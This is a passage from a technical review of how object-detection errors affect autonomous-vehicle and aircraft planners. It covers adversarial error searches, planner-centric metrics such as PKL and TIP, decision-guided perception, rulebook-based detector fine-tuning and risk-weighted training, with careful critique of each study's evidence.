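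This worked on two planners in five CARLA scenarios. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough, and the run still had an NDS of 0.98 out of 1. Most of the harmful error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, a strong camera and lidar detector, achieves on nuScenes. It was harder to make the planner fail at the simplest task, following a car in its lane, where the search had to remove 148 of 475 detections and the NDS was only 0.81.

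To estimate how likely such errors are, Sadeghi and colleagues trained a perception error model, a small network that imitates BEVFusion's mistakes, and calculated the probability of each harmful sequence under it. The sequences ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of real ones. That ranking may overstate the risk, because the researchers had also tuned the system until 100 random samples from the same model caused no collision in any scenario.

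The two findings are compatible, because a sequence can be more likely than most others and still be very rare. Suppose a detector misses a car in 1 percent of frames, independently. Over 390 frames, a sequence whose only miss falls on one particular frame is about a million times as likely as any particular sequence with four misses, but its probability is only 0.02 percent. Sadeghi and colleagues found that small random changes to their harmful sequences soon stopped the crashes, so few of the sequences similar to each one are harmful. There may still be very many harmful sequences, and they could not compute the total probability. The 100 samples without a crash rule out only a crash rate above about 3 percent per run, which is a very weak guarantee for a car.

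*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025; first submitted in November 2024) followed this up with a better error model. The earlier model changed each object separately and could not add objects. EMPERROR models the whole scene, so it can also produce false detections, duplicates, and errors that affect a group of parked cars together. The researchers trained it to imitate three camera detectors on nuScenes, then searched its internal variables for errors that would make a learned planner collide, keeping each variable within a fixed number of standard deviations of its average.

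For the detector BEVFormer, the planner's path hit another object in 3.4 percent of scenes with the model's most typical errors. The search raised this to 4.5 percent within one standard deviation and 6.2 percent within three, an increase of 85 percent. The increases for the other two detectors were 65 and 75 percent. The errors that caused these collisions were about as large as the real detector's errors, or smaller.

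The 6.2 percent is the share of scenes in which a deliberate search, with up to five attempts per scene, found a collision, so it is not an estimate of how often a car would crash. The test was also open loop, so a collision means that a three-second plan overlaps a recorded object. The planner was a simple prototype that already collided in 3.2 percent of scenes when given BEVFormer's real output.

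Both studies show that a high detection score does not guarantee safety, but neither estimates how often high-scoring detectors lead to unsafe driving in real traffic. Rare events are a problem here, as they are in rollout training. If a harmful sequence occurs in 0.02 percent of ordinary rollouts, a sample of 100 has only about a 2 percent chance of containing one.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the planner

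The best-known planner-centric metric is the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) introduced in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. PKL needs a planner that outputs probabilities, so they trained one on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. The planner takes as input a map and the objects around the car over the past two seconds. It predicts the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre-wide cell of a grid at a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds.

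To score a detector, the evaluator runs this planner twice on the same scene. Let P_t(x) be the probability of cell x at time t when the planner receives the true objects, and Q_t(x) the probability when it receives the detected ones. Then

PKL = Σₜ Σₓ P_t(x) ln( P_t(x) / Q_t(x) )

The PKL is zero if the detections are perfect and grows as the two forecasts diverge. In a simplified example with one moment and two cells, there is a pedestrian in the lane, and the planner assigns probability 0.9 to "stopped" and 0.1 to "further ahead" when the detections are perfect. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities change to 0.2 and 0.8, the PKL is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If it instead misses a parked car across the road and the probabilities change only to 0.88 and 0.12, the PKL is 0.002, whereas cross-entropy and mAP treated the two misses alike.

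For simplicity, the definition assumes that other road users do not react to the car and that the planner receives no new observations during the period it forecasts. The planner's most likely cell was correct only 19 percent of the time, and its average error was 1.27 metres.

When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from the true scene, PKL rose more for near and fast-moving ones, while NDS barely changed. They also showed online workers 75 scenes, using pairs of errors that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite orders. In 79 percent of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL about which errors were more dangerous. However, some workers' comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the survey measured perceived danger rather than collisions.

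In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL's rank correlation with mAP was 0.93 overall but only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. The choice of metric therefore matters much more for ranking good detectors than for telling them from bad ones. Schreier and colleagues' correlations may reflect the same effect, because they used half-trained detectors.

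Guo and colleagues also found that PKL partly measures scene difficulty. At night, the mAP of one leading detector fell from 0.53 to 0.37, yet its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better), possibly because there was less traffic to plan around. A stationary car scored well almost regardless of its detector. These patterns are reasonable for a measure of the consequences of detection errors, but they make average PKL depend heavily on which scenes are in the test set.

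The deeper objection is that PKL measures how much an error changes the car's behaviour, which can differ from how much harm the error does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) illustrates this with traffic cones. A car that makes a long detour around a cone that isn't there loses a little time. If it instead misjudges a real cone's position slightly, it may hit the cone while hardly changing its path. PKL would penalize the detour more because it changes the path more.

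Their alternative, called TIP, applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let a* be the best action given the true scene. For any other action a, TIP compares how strongly the planner prefers a* with the detector's output (q) and with the truth (p):

Δ(a) = [EU_q(a*) − EU_q(a)] − [EU_p(a*) − EU_p(a)]

EU is expected utility, and the score is the lowest Δ over all the actions the planner considers. In the paper's worked example, a car can drive on or brake hard. Driving on without a collision has a utility of 0, braking hard −5, and hitting a cone −10. The cone is actually at the side of the road, so driving on is better than braking by 5. The detector places the cone in the car's path, which makes driving on appear worse by 5, so the score is −5 − 5 = −10. If the detector had placed the cone at the opposite side of the road, the position error would have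 been larger but the score would have been zero.

Li and Yang's metric, TIP, also depends on how the car brakes. In one test, a car travelling at 14 metres per second fails to detect a stationary obstacle. With a planner that limits braking to 4 m/s² for comfort, the car needs about 30 metres to stop, and TIP rates a miss at that distance as the worst. At 20 metres the car would crash even if it detected the obstacle, so the miss makes less difference. PKL and distance-weighted scores rate the nearer miss as worse. A second planner brakes at up to 6 m/s² and stops the car in about 20 metres, so its critical distance is shorter.

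They also scored their own lidar detector after each of 15 rounds of ordinary training. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh round. This suggests that the later rounds mostly fixed errors that did not matter to the planner. The test is more relevant to retraining than a comparison between detectors because it follows a single network. However, it covers only one detector at one company, and the scores depend on that company's own planner.

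Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios. When the metrics disagreed, the drivers sided with TIP over PKL 61 percent of the time and with TIP over NDS 82 percent of the time. TIP, like PKL, was therefore validated against human opinion. Neither study correlates its metric with closed-loop collisions, and Schreier and colleagues tested neither metric, so it is still unknown whether TIP predicts crashes better than plain mAP. Any mistake in the planner's utilities also affects TIP scores, and Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

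Newer metrics express the harm from perception errors in physical units. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes one measure for the speed a car loses to a persistent false detection and another for the peak braking it needs after a missed object. PKL combines these two dangers in a single score.

### Probing the planner with hypothetical objects

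If a planner can reveal which errors matter, a car can use that information while driving, without retraining its detector. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, published such a method in November 2026 under the name Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP). It works in a loop:

1. A detector processes a small, low-resolution copy of the camera image, and the planner picks an action.
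2. The program adds a hypothetical vehicle to the scene at each point of a grid on the ground and checks whether the planner's action would change.
3. The detector runs again at higher resolution, but only on the parts of the image where an extra object would change the action, and on the detections that justify the current action.
4. The planner chooses again. The loop ends when it requests no new regions, or after three rounds.

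The main experiments use a controller that computes the braking needed to stop before any object in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. It decelerates if the required braking is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². At 10 metres per second, a stationary object requires 1 m/s² of braking at a distance of 10²/(2 × 1) = 50 metres, so if the road seems clear, the region to check is a strip about 50 metres long. Once the car is decelerating, only an object within about 14 metres would change the action, so the strip shrinks to that length. The parked car across the road is outside the strip in both cases.

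On three sets of recorded drives, the scene required braking in 10 to 24 percent of frames. In the other frames, missing an object could not have changed this controller's action, although a false detection could. Most of the misses that lower a detector's mAP may therefore have no effect on braking. DGSP chose the same action as high-resolution detection on the whole image in 97.5 to 98.7 percent of frames, while processing about a quarter as many pixels.

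Pham Cong and colleagues then tested braking in closed loop on 155 CARLA routes, with three random traffic variations per route, for a total of 465 rollouts per method. A separate program steered the car. They counted a collision as preventable if braking in time could have avoided it.

| Input to the braking controller | Missed braking episodes per rollout | Needless hard braking per rollout | Rollouts with a preventable collision |
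|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, 320 pixels wide | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
| Whole image, 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| Whole image, 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| Whole image, full resolution | 0.32 | 4.77 | 6 |
| DGSP (320 pixels plus selected regions at the 960-pixel scale) | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |
| True object positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

The reduction in needless hard braking is the best-supported result and is statistically significant compared with every other detector setting. There were too few collisions to conclude much from them. If DGSP and the 960-pixel detector were equally safe, seven collisions would split 2 to 5 or more unevenly about 45 percent of the time. Pham Cong and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of braking behaviour rather than driving safety.

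Checking part of an image worked better than checking all of it, and on the recorded drives the advantage came mostly from less unnecessary braking. When the researchers restricted the 960-pixel detector to the regions DGSP had chosen, its braking became nearly as precise as DGSP's on two of the three datasets. Higher resolution outside those regions had mainly added opportunities for false alarms.

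The regions depend on the planner, however. A repeat of the test used a controller that follows the curve of the car's path instead of a straight corridor. With regions computed for that controller, DGSP matched the action from whole-image detection in 97.1 to 98.5 percent of frames. With regions computed for the straight corridor, agreement fell to between 94.6 and 97.1 percent, and braking precision dropped by 14 to 22 percentage points. A planner that chose among 15 possible paths needed far more of the image, about two thirds of the pixels used in whole-image detection. The benefit of better detection also varies by planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), improvements to three detectors helped one planner in all three cases and another in only two.

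This dependence is a drawback for any method that builds one planner's priorities into a detector's weights, because a new planner may require retraining the detector. DGSP queries whichever planner is running, so its regions change when the planner is changed. It also keeps the detector's ordinary training, and other programs in the car can still use the same detector. Anyone proposing to retrain a detector for safety should show that retraining works better than DGSP or improves results when combined with it.

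Retraining can still help where the detector fails even at high resolution. Of the objects that required braking but that the low-resolution pass missed, DGSP found 41 percent on nuScenes, 51 percent on the second dataset and 75 percent on the third. Detection on the whole image at 960 pixels found 43, 56 and 75 percent, so DGSP was close to the limit of its detector. More than half of these objects on nuScenes were missed by both methods.

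## Driving simulation: fine-tuning a detector with penalties for broken safety rules

Fan and colleagues adapted their reward-tuning method to driving from earlier work with simpler rewards. Besides tuning for recall, Pinto and colleagues tuned a detector for mAP in 2023 and raised its score on COCO from 39.2 to 54.3. A similar detector of the same size, trained with hand-designed tricks instead of rewards, reached 47.1. Pinto and colleagues suggested that later work could reward a perception model for the performance of a whole system, such as a robot's success at grasping objects. Two recent methods for language models that accept images still compute their rewards from labels. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rewards the number of objects found, box overlap and correct classes, while *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards box overlap, well-judged confidence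 and the right output format. Neither reward has a safety term, so a good box on a parked car gets the same reward as an equally good box on a pedestrian in the lane.

In a 2022 workshop paper from Iowa State University, *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning*, Tan, Fan and colleagues trained a detector on driving rules using recorded images and a very simple simulation. In December 2024, Fan and mostly the same colleagues moved the idea to the CARLA simulator. This later work is the most direct test so far of fine-tuning a detector on a system-level safety objective.

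### The training loop

The detector is Pix2Seq, a 2021 design that treats object detection as writing a short text. It describes each object with five tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Four tokens give the edges of the object's bounding box and the fifth gives its class. The images are 384 by 384 pixels, so the vocabulary has 384 position tokens, plus 80 class tokens. The network produces the tokens one at a time, and each token's probability depends on the image and the earlier tokens. Fan and colleagues first trained the network on COCO with ordinary cross-entropy.

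Each training rollout then works as follows:

1. CARLA places the car at a random location and renders a camera image.
2. The network computes a probability for every possible token, and the program draws tokens at random according to those probabilities.
3. The program combines the resulting boxes with depth and radar data to estimate each object's position, size and speed.
4. A fixed controller turns this list of objects into an acceleration command.
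5. CARLA moves the world forward by 0.1 seconds and renders the next image.
6. After 100 steps, or 10 seconds of driving, the program scores the rollout using the true positions of all objects.

The random draws make a difference even when the network is confident. If the best value for each token has a probability of 0.9, a box gets all five best values only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Many alternatives are harmless, such as an edge that is one pixel off, but others move an object out of the lane or give it the wrong class.

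The controller sets only the car's speed. It applies the stopping-distance rule from the pedestrian example to each object ahead in the lane. For a moving vehicle, it allows a higher speed because that vehicle also needs some distance to stop. CARLA's built-in autopilot controls the other traffic, which includes 35 types of vehicles and 50 types of pedestrians.

### Four rules and their scores

A rulebook is a set of driving rules, each of which gives a rollout a violation score. The score is zero if the car follows the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. Rulebooks can also rank their rules by priority, but Fan and colleagues add the scores without ranking the rules.

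In the formulas below, v is the car's speed, a its acceleration and b its comfortable braking rate. Object i is at distance dᵢ ahead in the same lane. A rollout's score is the sum over its time steps.

| Rule | Score for one time step |
|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | v² for each object closer than a very small distance, otherwise 0 |
| Keep enough clearance | Σᵢ max(0, cᵢ − dᵢ) |
| Do not brake needlessly | max(0, −a) if the road is clear, otherwise 0 |
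| Make progress | max(0, r − a/a_target) if the road is clear and a_target is positive, otherwise 0 |

The collision score uses the square of the speed because the energy of an impact grows that way. In the clearance rule, cᵢ is the distance the car should keep. For a pedestrian it is the car's own stopping distance:

cᵢ = v² / (2b)

For a vehicle that is moving away at speed vᵢ and can brake at a rate of up to bᵢ, the required distance is smaller:

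cᵢ = max(0, v² / (2b) − vᵢ² / (2bᵢ))

These formulas come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the distances a car must keep to avoid causing a collision. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a comfortable braking rate of 4 m/s², the required clearance to a pedestrian is 15² / (2 × 4) = 28.1 metres. If the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the violation score for that step is 8.1. If the object is instead a car that is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², the required clearance falls to 21.9 metres and the score to 1.9.

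RSS normally also includes the distance a car covers during the delay before its brakes respond. Fan and colleagues set this delay to zero. A delay of half a second would add at least 7.5 metres at this speed, so their rule is less strict than a real car would need.

The road counts as clear when every object in the lane is farther away than cᵢ + vτ + ½bτ², where τ is a time buffer. With a buffer of one second, the pedestrian in the example would have to be more than 45.1 metres away. If so, braking at 3 m/s² would add 3 to the score at each step. In the progress rule, a_target is the acceleration the controller's formula gives for a clear road, and r is the share of it that the car must reach. A car that holds its speed when it should accelerate adds r, which is at most 1.

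Perception errors can raise these scores quickly. Suppose the car in the example can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the detector places the pedestrian correctly, the controller brakes hard, the clearance becomes sufficient after about 0.7 seconds, and the total score is about 29. If the detector's box instead puts the pedestrian on the pavement for the first five frames, the car accelerates at 3 m/s² during those frames. Even with full braking afterwards, it hits the pedestrian at 8.8 m/s. The impact adds 78 to the score and the clearance violations add about 224, for a total of about 302.

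The clearance rule thus contributes far more than the collision itself. This gives training a signal before any crash happens, but also makes the balance between the rules depend partly on their units.

### How a violation changes the detector

Each token's reward combines a perception reward with a rulebook reward:

r = β r_pc + (1 − β) r_rb

Here r is the total reward, not the progress threshold, and β is a constant between 0 and 1.

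The perception reward, r_pc, is a fixed amount w for every box that has the right label and enough overlap with the true box. If a box is wrong, the program replaces its tokens with the correct ones from the simulator and gives the replacements the reward w.

The rulebook reward, r_rb, is zero unless a wrong box triggers a violation, in which case it is the violation score from that step to the end of the rollout. The program again replaces the wrong tokens with the correct ones before it updates the network.

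As written, the rulebook reward is positive when the car breaks a rule. If the program applied it to the tokens that the network had drawn, training would make dangerous mistakes more likely. The replacement prevents this, but it also changes what kind of training this is. Let V be the violation score, ŷ the box the network drew and y* the correct box. A policy gradient with −V as the reward would change the weights in the direction

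−V ∇ln p_θ(ŷ | o)

whereas the method of Fan and colleagues uses

V ∇ln p_θ(y* | o)

Training on the correct label with cross-entropy and multiplying the loss by V gives the second expression. The program supplies the correct box, whereas in trial-and-error learning the network would have to sample it by chance and receive a better reward for it. The rollouts determine which images the network sees, which mistakes count and how much weight each one gets. The method is therefore closer to supervised training weighted by severity than to ordinary reinforcement learning.

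This may explain how the method could work with so little driving. Finding good outputs by trial and error would probably take thousands of rollouts, because the results of whole rollouts are noisy, but a network given the correct labels does not need to search. This also fits the training curves, in which the loss approaches zero after 10 of the 20 rounds. A weighted label loss approaches zero when the network assigns high probability to the correct boxes or stops making mistakes that trigger violations.

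The method needs a correct label for every harmful mistake. CARLA provides these automatically, but on a real road someone would have to produce them. This version therefore loses one advantage of learning from outcomes, which is that it can work without labels.

Fan and colleagues do not report β or w, but with β = 0.5 and w = 1, the wrong box in the first frame of the example would get a weight of about 151. If a wrong box on a parked car affected nothing, it would get a weight of 0.5, about 300 times smaller.

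However, a large weight does not always identify the decisive mistake. In the example, the car could still stop in time after two wrong frames but not after three, so the last two of the five mistakes make the impact harder but do not cause it. All five wrong boxes still get similar scores, from about 302 for the first to about 253 for the fifth, because each box's score counts the violations from its own frame onward.

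The reward as written also doesn't make clear how it treats two kinds of error. It scores boxes, but a pedestrian the detector misses has no box, so there are no tokens to reward or replace. A false detection has a box but no true object to replace it with. The code may handle both cases, for instance by adding the missing boxes. If it doesn't, the training would overlook complete misses, which are often the most dangerous errors. *Visual-RFT++* has a similar gap. Liu and colleagues average the overlap reward over the boxes the model reports, so omitting an object doesn't lower the reward. Yu and colleagues include the number of objects in their reward and penalize missed ones.

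### Violation scores on a new map

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned three detectors, one with only the rulebook reward, one with only the perception reward and one with both. All training took place in clear weather. They tested the detectors in clear weather and in fog, on a CARLA map not used in training. Lower scores are better.

| Reward used in training | Collision | Clearance | Needless braking | Progress | Total |
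|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather: rules only | 25.10 | 51.36 | 0 | 0 | 76.46 |
| Clear weather: perception only | 42.79 | 56.84 | 1.98 | 4.01 | 105.61 |
| Clear weather: both | 45.65 | 54.15 | 0 | 2.48 | 102.28 |
| Fog: rules only | 47.40 | 81.35 | 0 | 0.62 | 129.37 |
| Fog: perception only | 303.59 | 171.37 | 2.40 | 1.94 | 479.31 |
| Fog: both | 86.10 | 73.07 | 0.60 | 4.26 | 164.04 |

Training on the rules alone gave the lowest total in both conditions, 28 percent lower than training on the perception reward in clear weather and 73 percent lower in fog. The detector trained on rules had almost no progress violations. A stationary car on a clear road would incur one at every step, so the car did not achieve the low total by standing still.

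The results include no crash counts or error bars, so it is hard to tell how many crashes the training prevented. In clear weather, the collision scores for the rules-only and perception-only detectors differ by 17.7, the amount added by one time step of contact at 4.2 metres per second (15 km/h). In fog, they differ by 256, which corresponds to one step at 16 metres per second (58 km/h). Fan and colleagues do not state how many scenarios they tested or whether the scores are sums or averages. A single crash could account for either difference if the scores are sums, but the evidence is far stronger if they are averages over hundreds of scenarios.

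The clearance scores in clear weather are also similar for all three detectors, between 51 and 57. This may be partly because pedestrians step into the lane, which can break the rule even with perfect perception. A test using the true object positions would have shown how low the scores can go with this controller and traffic, but Fan and colleagues do not report one.

### Accuracy on objects that matter to the rules

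They also measured accuracy separately for objects that count toward the violation scores, meaning those in the car's lane and moving in its direction, and for all other objects. This comparison is the best evidence that the training worked as intended. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on the first group, and the second is for all other objects.

| Fog density | Rules only | Perception only | Both |
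|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.78 / 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 0.05 | 0.69 / 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.13 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.03 |

In clear weather, the detector fine-tuned with rule penalties was 30 percentage points more accurate than the other fine-tuned detector on dangerous objects and 8 points less accurate on harmless ones. A small network could produce this pattern by giving up some accuracy on harmless objects to do better on dangerous ones. However, the figures compare two fine-tuned detectors, so they do not show how accuracy changed during fine-tuning.

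Fan and colleagues do not report how many objects they counted. If each figure came from 100 independent objects, the 30-point difference would be nearly five standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance, while the 8-point difference would be slightly more than one standard error. Successive frames usually show the same objects, so the number of independent objects may be small even if the test contained thousands of images.

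In fog at a density of 40, the detector trained on rules was more accurate on both groups of objects. On objects that the rules ignore, it scored 0.40, against 0.05 for the detector trained on the perception reward. This does not fit a trade-off, because giving more weight to dangerous objects should not help with harmless ones. More likely, something about the perception reward made that detector fragile in general.

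One possible explanation is that the perception reward made the network forget some of what it learned from the varied photographs in COCO, because that reward trains it on every box in thousands of similar clear-weather images. The rulebook reward changes the network only when a mistake has consequences, so it may preserve more. The detector trained on both rewards also held up in fog, so this explanation holds only if the violation scores were large enough to outweigh the perception part of its reward. If it is correct, much of the gap between 129 and 479 reflects how much each detector retained from its earlier training and has little to do with safety priorities.

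Higher accuracy also did not reliably come with lower violation scores. In clear weather, the detector trained on both rewards was more accurate on the objects that count than the one trained on perception alone (0.78 against 0.54), yet its total violation score was only 3 percent lower and its collision score was slightly higher. In fog at density 40, it was more accurate than the rules-only detector on both groups of objects, but its total violation score was 27 percent higher. If the violation scores depend on a handful of crashes, they would vary like this by chance. Accuracy might also leave out something important, such as how early the detector finds an object.

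### The missing comparisons

Fan and colleagues give no violation scores for the detector before fine-tuning. They show its boxes next to those of a fine-tuned detector in only one scene, where the fine-tuned detector's boxes are visibly better. The experiment therefore does not establish that training on rules made the car safer. Any training on CARLA images might help a detector that has learned only from photographs.

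The comparison also lacks a detector fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy on the same images. The perception reward is similar because it also trains on correct boxes, but it differs in ways that could hurt accuracy. It reinforces the network's own box whenever the overlap is good enough, even if the box is somewhat misplaced, and it may skip objects for which the network drew no box. Ordinary training would use the exact box for every labelled object and might have produced a stronger baseline.

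The three detectors also learned from different images. Each one drove its own rollouts from random starting points, so each saw different streets and near misses. With only 100 rollouts per detector, a few unusual scenes could have affected the outcome. Training all three on one shared set of images, each with its own loss, would separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

The most informative test would replace the violation score with a fixed weight. A program could look up in CARLA which objects are ahead in the lane and multiply their cross-entropy by, say, 10, without scoring any rollouts. If this worked as well as the violation score, the safety benefit would come from a simple list of important objects. Better results with the violation score would be good evidence that rollout outcomes contain useful information about severity.

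The training rollouts total only about 17 minutes of simulated driving. Neighbouring images are almost identical, so the 10,000 images probably contain only a few hundred distinct situations. According to the published algorithm, the network's weights changed once per round, or 20 times. However, the whole experiment ran on one consumer graphics card, so other groups could repeat it many times with different random seeds at little cost.

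### The 2022 version on recorded images

The workshop paper does compare the detector before and after fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues used YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector, and 849 scenes from nuScenes, holding out 30 percent for validation. They trained the detector on labels, then fine-tuned it with feedback from three driving rules.

The simulation was much simpler than CARLA. It treated each recorded frame as a static scene. The detector processed the image once, then a simulated car started from rest and drove toward the objects in the image for up to 20 seconds or 70 metres. Lidar data supplied the distance to each object. Because the car never received a new image, a pedestrian the detector missed stayed undetected for the entire run. The controller could only brake, hold speed or accelerate.

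The rules covered collisions with pedestrians, collisions with other objects, and keeping a steady speed within a certain distance of an object. Violation scores for the two collision rules grew with the speed of impact. Tan and colleagues squared the violation scores, gave more serious rules a higher weight, and used the average as a loss. They then compared the detectors on 50 test scenes.

| Training | Precision | Recall | mAP at IoU 0.5 | Scenes with lower / higher / unchanged violations |
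|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.675 | 0.418 | 0.574 | – |
| Then rules and labels | 0.634 | 0.426 | 0.533 | 19 / 5 / 26 |
| Then rules only | 0.656 | 0.426 | 0.511 | 24 / 0 / 26 |

Both versions lost accuracy, but the simulated car broke the rules less. Training on rules only lowered the violation score by an average of 305 in the 24 scenes that improved, or about 147 per scene over all 50. Training with both losses lowered it by about 91 per scene over all 50. Of the 26 scenes that stayed the same after training on rules only, 15 had no violations to begin with and 11 kept the violations they had.

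Chance can't plausibly explain 24 improvements and no deteriorations in these scenes. But the result comes from a single trained network, and its cause is uncertain. Recall rose slightly while precision fell, so the detector may simply have reported more objects and made the car stop more often. A car that stopped well short of every object would break none of the three rules. Fan and colleagues closed this loophole in 2024 by adding the rules on needless braking and progress.

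It is also unclear how the rule loss could have reached the detector. Tan and colleagues wrote the controller, the simulator and the rules in PyTorch, a programming library that calculates derivatives automatically. However, the controller chooses among its three commands by comparing distances with fixed thresholds, and this choice has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The second stage of training also dropped most of the random image changes, such as shifting and scaling, that make a detector more robust. Tan and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the lower accuracy. They did not train a detector through the same second stage with the label loss alone, which would have shown how much of the change came from the rules.

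### Later work

Searches up to December 2026 found no conference or journal version of the 2024 study, no replication, and no direct successor that tunes a detector on violation scores. According to Iowa State University's *PhD Preliminary Oral Exam* (2025), Fan presented the same work in a doctoral examination in February 2025, along with new measures for checking whether a classifier's probabilities are accurate. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2024 study, has kept working on rulebooks with Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli. Iowa State University describes their framework as a way for autonomous systems to rank competing goals instead of combining them into a single cost function. The framework deals with how a vehicle chooses its actions, so it does not test whether rules can improve a detector.

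Rewards very similar to the four rules have since become common in training planners. *Apollo World* (2026) penalizes collisions, insufficient clearance and slow progress in simulated rollouts, but freezes the network's encoders, the parts that process its input, during this stage. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives a proposed action −1 for each traffic rule it violates, +1 for each it satisfies and 0 for each that does not apply. This reward does not score detections separately, and unlike a violation score, it treats slight and severe breaches alike. Both methods also penalize departures from recorded or expert driving, a safeguard that Fan and colleagues did not use.

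*AXE* (2026) goes further in protecting the original network by leaving all 48.3 million pretrained parameters unchanged and training 0.54 million new ones inside the planner, using rewards from closed-loop simulation. This takes less computation and is less likely to damage what the network has already learned, but it can't fix perception errors. The system filters possible paths using its own perception of the road ahead, and *AXE* lists missed detections among the errors that can get past the filter. A robot-navigation study, *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), is an exception because one of its training schemes also uses the reward to update the perception network.

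## Aircraft simulation: training on risk computed in advance

In a 2022 study, Corso and colleagues calculated the danger of each possible mistake before training, rather than scoring mistakes in a running simulator as Fan and colleagues did. This risk served as an extra term in the loss and as a guide to which images to include.

Their main test concerns a detector that finds other aircraft in camera images, so that a collision avoidance system can direct the plane to climb or descend to avoid them. Today's systems find other aircraft mainly through transponders, radios that answer queries with an aircraft's identity and altitude. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, note that gliders and ultralights may not carry transponders, so detecting them requires other sensors, such as cameras or radar.

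### Calculating the cost of a missed aircraft

The risk calculation needs no images because Corso and colleagues replace the detector with an error model, π_e(ε | s), which gives the probability of error ε when the world is in state s. For the aircraft, ε is 1 if the detector misses the other aircraft and 0 otherwise. They ran an ordinary detector on 10,000 simulated images and fitted a small network to the results to predict the chance of a detection from the difference in altitude and the time left before the two aircraft meet.

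Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment the two aircraft meet, when the cost is 150 minus their vertical separation in metres. As a simplified example, suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude and the detector has a 50 percent chance of finding the other aircraft each second. After the first detection, the aircraft with the detector climbs at 8 metres per second until they meet.

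| Seconds left | Cost after a detection | Average cost after a miss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 150 | 8 |
| 2 | 134 | 146 | 12 |
| 3 | 126 | 140 | 14 |
| 4 | 118 | 133 | 15 |

With two seconds left, a detection leads to 16 metres of separation and a cost of 134. A miss leaves one second, when the cost is equally likely to be 142 or 150, an average of 146. Each row is calculated from the one above it in this way. The full calculation covers about 100,000 combinations of altitude difference, vertical speed, time left and previous command, and takes less than ten seconds on one desktop processor.

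Corso and colleagues use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) to allow for differences between the error model and the newly trained detector. CVaR is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, where α is set between 0 and 1, so a higher α means averaging fewer outcomes.

Suppose the detector misses with three seconds left. The final cost is then 134 with probability 0.5, 142 with probability 0.25, and 150 with probability 0.25. With α = 0, all outcomes count and the CVaR is the ordinary average, 140. With α = 0.5, the worst half consists of 142 and 150 in equal parts, so the CVaR is 146. With α = 0.75, only the worst quarter counts and the CVaR is 150.

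The risk function is the CVaR of the future cost if the network makes error ε in state s and all later errors follow the error model:

ρ_α(s, ε) = CVaR_α[ future cost after error ε in state s ]

### Using the risk in training

The first use of this function is in the loss. If the true state is s and the network's estimate is ŝ, the loss for one example is

L(s, ŝ) + λ ρ_α(s, ŝ − s)

Here L is the ordinary loss and the constant λ sets the weight of the risk term. A detector's confidence threshold has no useful derivative, so Corso and colleagues average the risks of detecting and missing the aircraft, weighted by the confidence p. With three seconds left in the example, the risk term is 126p + 140(1 − p), which falls steadily as the confidence rises.

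The second use is in choosing training images. Each state gets a weight equal to the risk of the worst error minus the risk of no error:

w_α(s) = max_ε ρ_α(s, ε) − ρ_α(s, 0)

For the aircraft, this is the difference between missing and detecting, shown in the last column of the table. A program draws states at random, keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight, and renders an image for each one it keeps. The labels and the loss stay the same.

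Because of the subtraction, hopeless states get little weight. With one second left, the risk is high whether or not the detector finds the other aircraft, so a better detector would hardly help. States with a lot of time left also get little weight, because the controller would not yet order a climb even after a detection. The highest weights go to states with just enough time to avoid the collision. Climbing 50 metres at 8 metres per second takes a little over six seconds, so with about that much time left, missing the aircraft in one more image can decide the outcome.

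### The pendulum test

Corso and colleagues first tried both uses on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. A small network estimates the pendulum's angle and speed from two consecutive noisy images, and a fixed controller chooses the motor's torque. The run fails when the pendulum leans more than 45 degrees.

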